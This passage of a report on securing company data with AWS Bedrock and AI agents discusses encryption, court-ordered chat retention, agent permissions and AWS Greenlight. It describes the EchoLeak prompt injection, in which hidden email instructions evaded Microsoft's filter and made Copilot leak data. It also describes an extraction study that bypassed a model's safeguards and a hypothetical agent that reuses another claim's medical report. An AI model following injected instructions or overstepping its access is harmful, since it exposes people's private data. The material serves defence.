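Companies also need to check where their data is stored. Some customers let Bedrock send requests to other Regions when one is busy. AWS then keeps any stored prompts in the Region that processed them, which could make an insurer break its promise to hold medical data in one country.

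### The limits of encryption

Rodgers and Scott Conklin, an AWS specialist, wrote a post on encryption for an AWS blog because executives moving to the cloud asked about data protection more than most other subjects. They pointed out that data protection can also mean backups, high availability or long-term storage. For example, encrypting a file doesn't make it recoverable if someone deletes it and there is no backup.

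Encryption turns data into unreadable text that only someone with the right key can decrypt. AWS describes it as an additional layer above basic access control. Someone who steals a disk or intercepts a message can't read the data without the key. But encryption won't stop a curious employee whose account has permission to decrypt the file, or an attacker who has taken over that account.

According to AWS's *Data encryption*, Bedrock encrypts data in transit and lets customers manage the keys for some stored items, including the jobs that customise a model. If the insurer controls the key, it can cut off access to its tuned model by disabling that key. But the model works on readable text during a request, so what goes into the prompt matters more than how strong the encryption is.

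### What a model can remember

A promise not to train on prompts is valuable because models can reproduce their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models by giving each the start of a passage and repeatedly asking it to continue. They recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without needing to bypass safeguards. After bypassing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, they recovered nearly 96% of a book almost word for word. They recovered only about 4% from GPT-4.1.

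A model is much less likely to reproduce a claim letter than Harry Potter, because the novel probably appears many times in the training data and the researchers already knew which words to ask for. All four models are also old now. Still, the experiment shows that safeguards on a commercial product don't reliably stop it from revealing memorised text, so it is safer to leave private data out of training.

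If AWS keeps its promise, the insurer's prompts can't come back through a shared model in this way. Fine-tuning is different because the insurer itself puts the data into training. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* states that Bedrock uses fine-tuning data only for fine-tuning and doesn't share it with third parties. Fine-tuning produces a private copy of the model, so the main risk is the insurer's own staff. The insurer should remove names and diagnoses before fine-tuning, even if it would allow them in a prompt, and restrict the tuned model to people who were already allowed to read the letters.

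### When a court tells a provider to keep chats

A court order can prevent a provider from deleting data on schedule. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the records as possible evidence. The order applied even to chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days.

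According to OpenAI, the order covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as companies that connected their own software to its models without a zero-retention agreement. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version and companies with such an agreement. From 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats, but it still had to hold records it had already preserved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

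The preservation order would have covered an insurance employee's personal Plus account, even if her employer's Enterprise account was exempt. She could have pasted in a claimant's letter, deleted the chat the same afternoon and wrongly assumed it would soon be gone. Zero retention protects data better than a promise to delete it later, because the provider has no stored text that a court could order it to keep. AWS's systems hold Fable traffic for 30 days, so a court could order that text kept.

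## What changes when AI agents can reach company data?

So far the insurer's assistant has only read text and written an answer. An AI agent uses a model that also takes actions, such as reading files or calling other software, to complete a task. A claims agent might open a claimant's file, find that a medical report is missing, email her doctor for it and then draft a decision.

The agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and a list of tools, such as "open claim" or "send email", and writes a request, known as a tool call, to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and then the model picks the next step. By the end, the prompt may hold material from a dozen systems, none of which an employee chose to include.

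### Treating an agent as an account

In September 2025, Dave Vellante of theCUBE asked Rodgers what managing agents would mean for security. Rodgers said an agent is "really no different than a human account or a system account" once the company defines "the lanes in which it operates". He said AWS and the CISOs he talks to both see agents this way. A system account belongs to a program, such as the one that backs up the insurer's files each night. Companies have restricted such accounts for years, so on this view they already know most of what they need to know to control agents.

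Rodgers concluded that least privilege "does not go away". Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. An agent processing a claim has to read that claim, but it doesn't need access to payroll data or permission to delete anything.

The agent should also have its own account. If it uses a handler's login, the logs can't show whether the agent or the handler opened a file. But an agent that serves every handler needs access to all their claims, and a handler could then use it to read a file she has no right to open. As with retrieval, the insurer's software should check the handler's permissions as well as the agent's.

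Rodgers also wants agents included in entitlement reviews, which regulated companies already have to carry out. In these reviews, the company lists what each account can reach, and someone who knows the work confirms or removes each permission. He didn't say how often agents should be reviewed. A review every few months may suit staff whose jobs change slowly, but a developer can connect an agent to a new tool in an afternoon, so it makes sense to review an agent each time it is connected to one.

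Rodgers expects agents to start with "very narrow sets of permissions" and to gain more as monitoring shows that they behave as the company thinks they do. The claims agent might begin by drafting letters for a handler to send. Later it could send simple acknowledgements itself, while people still made every decision to refuse a claim.

Rodgers gave no threshold for widening access, and a short trial can miss a low error rate. If the agent makes no mistakes in 300 letters, its true error rate could still be about 1%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At 50,000 letters a year, that would be about 500 letters with mistakes.

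### "One step further"

Rodgers compared worries about agents to worries about the cloud 15 years earlier, when customers asked where their data was and whether they could secure it in someone else's data centre. He conceded that agents "take it one step further". He imagined an agent that did what the company expected, plus three things nobody had foreseen. The company would need the discipline to review what happened and revisit its governance, meaning its rules about what agents may do and who decides. Vellante asked whether there would always be a human in the loop, and Rodgers said it was too early to know.

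His example doesn't fit the comparison to a system account well. A backup program does the same thing every night, whereas an agent chooses its own steps and can combine its permissions in ways nobody planned. Suppose the claims agent can't find a medical report and takes one from the claimant's earlier claim. It has stayed within its permissions, but she may never have agreed to that use of the report. The insurer should limit the agent to one claim at a time, which is more reliable than telling it not to take reports from other claims.

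Rodgers cited ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence of disciplined governance, saying that AWS was the first to achieve it and that other providers had followed. The standard, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor then checks whether it meets the requirements.

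A certificate shows that the auditor found such a system in place, but it has much the same limits as a SOC 2 report. The standard also sets no minimum level for how well a model must resist attack, and AWS's certificate doesn't cover an agent that the insurer builds on AWS. The certificate supports Rodgers's point about AWS's own discipline, but he was talking about the controls that customers need.

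### Correct permissions and a leak anyway

The strongest objection to treating agents as accounts is that permissions control what data an agent can reach but not whose instructions it follows. An outsider can therefore use prompt injection to exploit an agent's legitimate access.

EchoLeak is a well-documented flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. Copilot searches an employee's mail, files and chats to answer her questions. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Ravia (2025) gave the team's account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

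An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions that got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. When she later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, its search could retrieve that email along with internal documents. Copilot would then follow the instructions and put sensitive details in its answer, in a form that her software sent to the outsider without her clicking on anything.

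INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, in its database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, trying a fix in April and finding further problems in May. Microsoft said that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, also report no evidence that criminals used the flaw. EchoLeak therefore shows only that such a theft was possible. Aim sells protection against these attacks, but Microsoft's fix is good evidence that the flaw was real.

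An entitlement review would probably have found nothing wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* quotes the researchers as saying Copilot gave users access only to their own files, which could still contain sensitive information. Ravia adds that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a related problem in Amazon Q for Business, an assistant that Rodgers recommended in his 2025 interview. An attacker could extract data through links in the assistant's answers. Amazon had dealt with this before the interview by no longer displaying the links.

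People fall for fraudulent emails too, which supports Rodgers's comparison. But an employee can ask a colleague about an odd request, and a trick that fools one person may not fool the next, whereas a message that works on one copy of an AI assistant may well work on all of them.

### How far narrow permissions help

Narrow permissions limit the damage because an attacker can steal only what the agent can reach. EchoLeak put the user's Copilot chat history at risk, along with anything Copilot had fetched from her company's systems. If the claims agent can open only the current claim, a successful attack exposes one claimant instead of thousands.

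This defence stops working when the task requires the sensitive data. The programmer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written and can send data out. Removing any one of these would block the theft, but the claims agent needs all three because it reads medical reports, opens letters from strangers and sends email.

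The insurer can still weaken each part. It could let the agent write only to the claimant's address on file, so that she could obtain little beyond her own records by sending a hostile letter. Those records might include a fraud investigator's notes, so the insurer should store the notes where the agent can't open them. It could also have a handler approve any email that contains medical details, although the reviews would take up some of the time the agent saves.

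Ravia proposes a stricter kind of least privilege, in which an email from outside the company can't make the model draw on internal data. Reddy and Gujral similarly recommend access controls that depend on where content came from. An ordinary account's permissions, by contrast, don't change with what its user has just read. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that an assistant that ignores outside messages may miss something relevant, and some agents can't ignore them, such as a claims agent that receives a claimant's letter.

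Rodgers's advice to widen an agent's access as it proves reliable is weakest against this threat. The agent's record on a thousand ordinary letters is decent evidence of how it will handle more of them, but almost no evidence of how it would handle one written to deceive it. Before giving the agent more access, the insurer should have testers attack it with that access switched on.

### AWS Greenlight

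On 1 December 2026, at its re:Invent conference, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that enforces a company's rules on its AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, explains that many companies have a person review an agent's important decisions, which leaves the agent constantly waiting. Rodgers gave his interview more than a year earlier, so it isn't evidence of his view of Greenlight.

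Garman used arithmetic to argue for it, as Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of error in each of 1,000 loops, he said, it has only about a 35% chance of getting everything right. The figure is nearer 37%, and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. His general point is still sound for long tasks.

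According to Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, Greenlight works like this:

1. It denies an agent every tool and network destination until the company allows it.
2. The company selects materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from them.
3. Greenlight uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules, to find rules that conflict and routes to data outside the agent's approved access.
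4. Staff see which recorded tool calls a proposed rule would have blocked, then approve or reject it.
5. A gateway outside the agent checks each tool call against the approved rules, so the agent can't change or bypass them.

AWS already had an outside gateway, AgentCore Policy, which checks each request before an agent can use a tool. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says Greenlight adds three capabilities. It examines every order in which an agent could call its tools, allows rules that depend on earlier steps, and finds permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

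Those additions address a gap in ordinary account permissions. An account can typically allow the claims agent to read medical reports and send email, or forbid either one. A Greenlight rule could allow both but stop the agent from emailing anyone except the claimant once it has opened a report. After deployment, the company can also give Greenlight records of recent activity, and the service will propose new rules for staff to approve. Staff should read these proposals critically, because the records may include things the agent should not have done.

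The proofs have limits, which Dickson says AWS documents candidly. They assume that tools report their actions accurately, so an identity check that wrongly returns "verified" defeats any rule that relies on it. They cover only the gateways the company names and don't rule out access to others. Proofs can show that a set of rules is consistent, but not that the rules are right. If the insurer lets the agent pay claims of up to $500, a $400 payment to the wrong person would still follow the rules.

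EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) reports Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, as saying that Greenlight lets users ask whether data is reachable and whether anyone can prove the answer. *AWS re:Invent takeaways* (Faye, 2026) reports a stronger claim from John Furrier of theCUBE, a paid media partner of the conference, that companies can prove agents won't touch sensitive data. Such a proof would be valuable for payroll records, which the claims agent never needs, but it can't apply to the medical reports that the agent has to read.

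Greenlight should stop some prompt injections. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst CBINEWS quotes, points out that the gateway can still block a forbidden action if a misleading instruction makes an agent attempt it. This works only if every relevant action passes through the gateway. In EchoLeak, the data left when the employee's own software displayed Copilot's answer, and it travelled through a Microsoft service that the software trusted, so a check on Copilot's tool calls would probably have missed it. The insurer therefore also needs to control what its claims software loads when it displays an answer, and to check whether any approved destination can pass data on to someone else.
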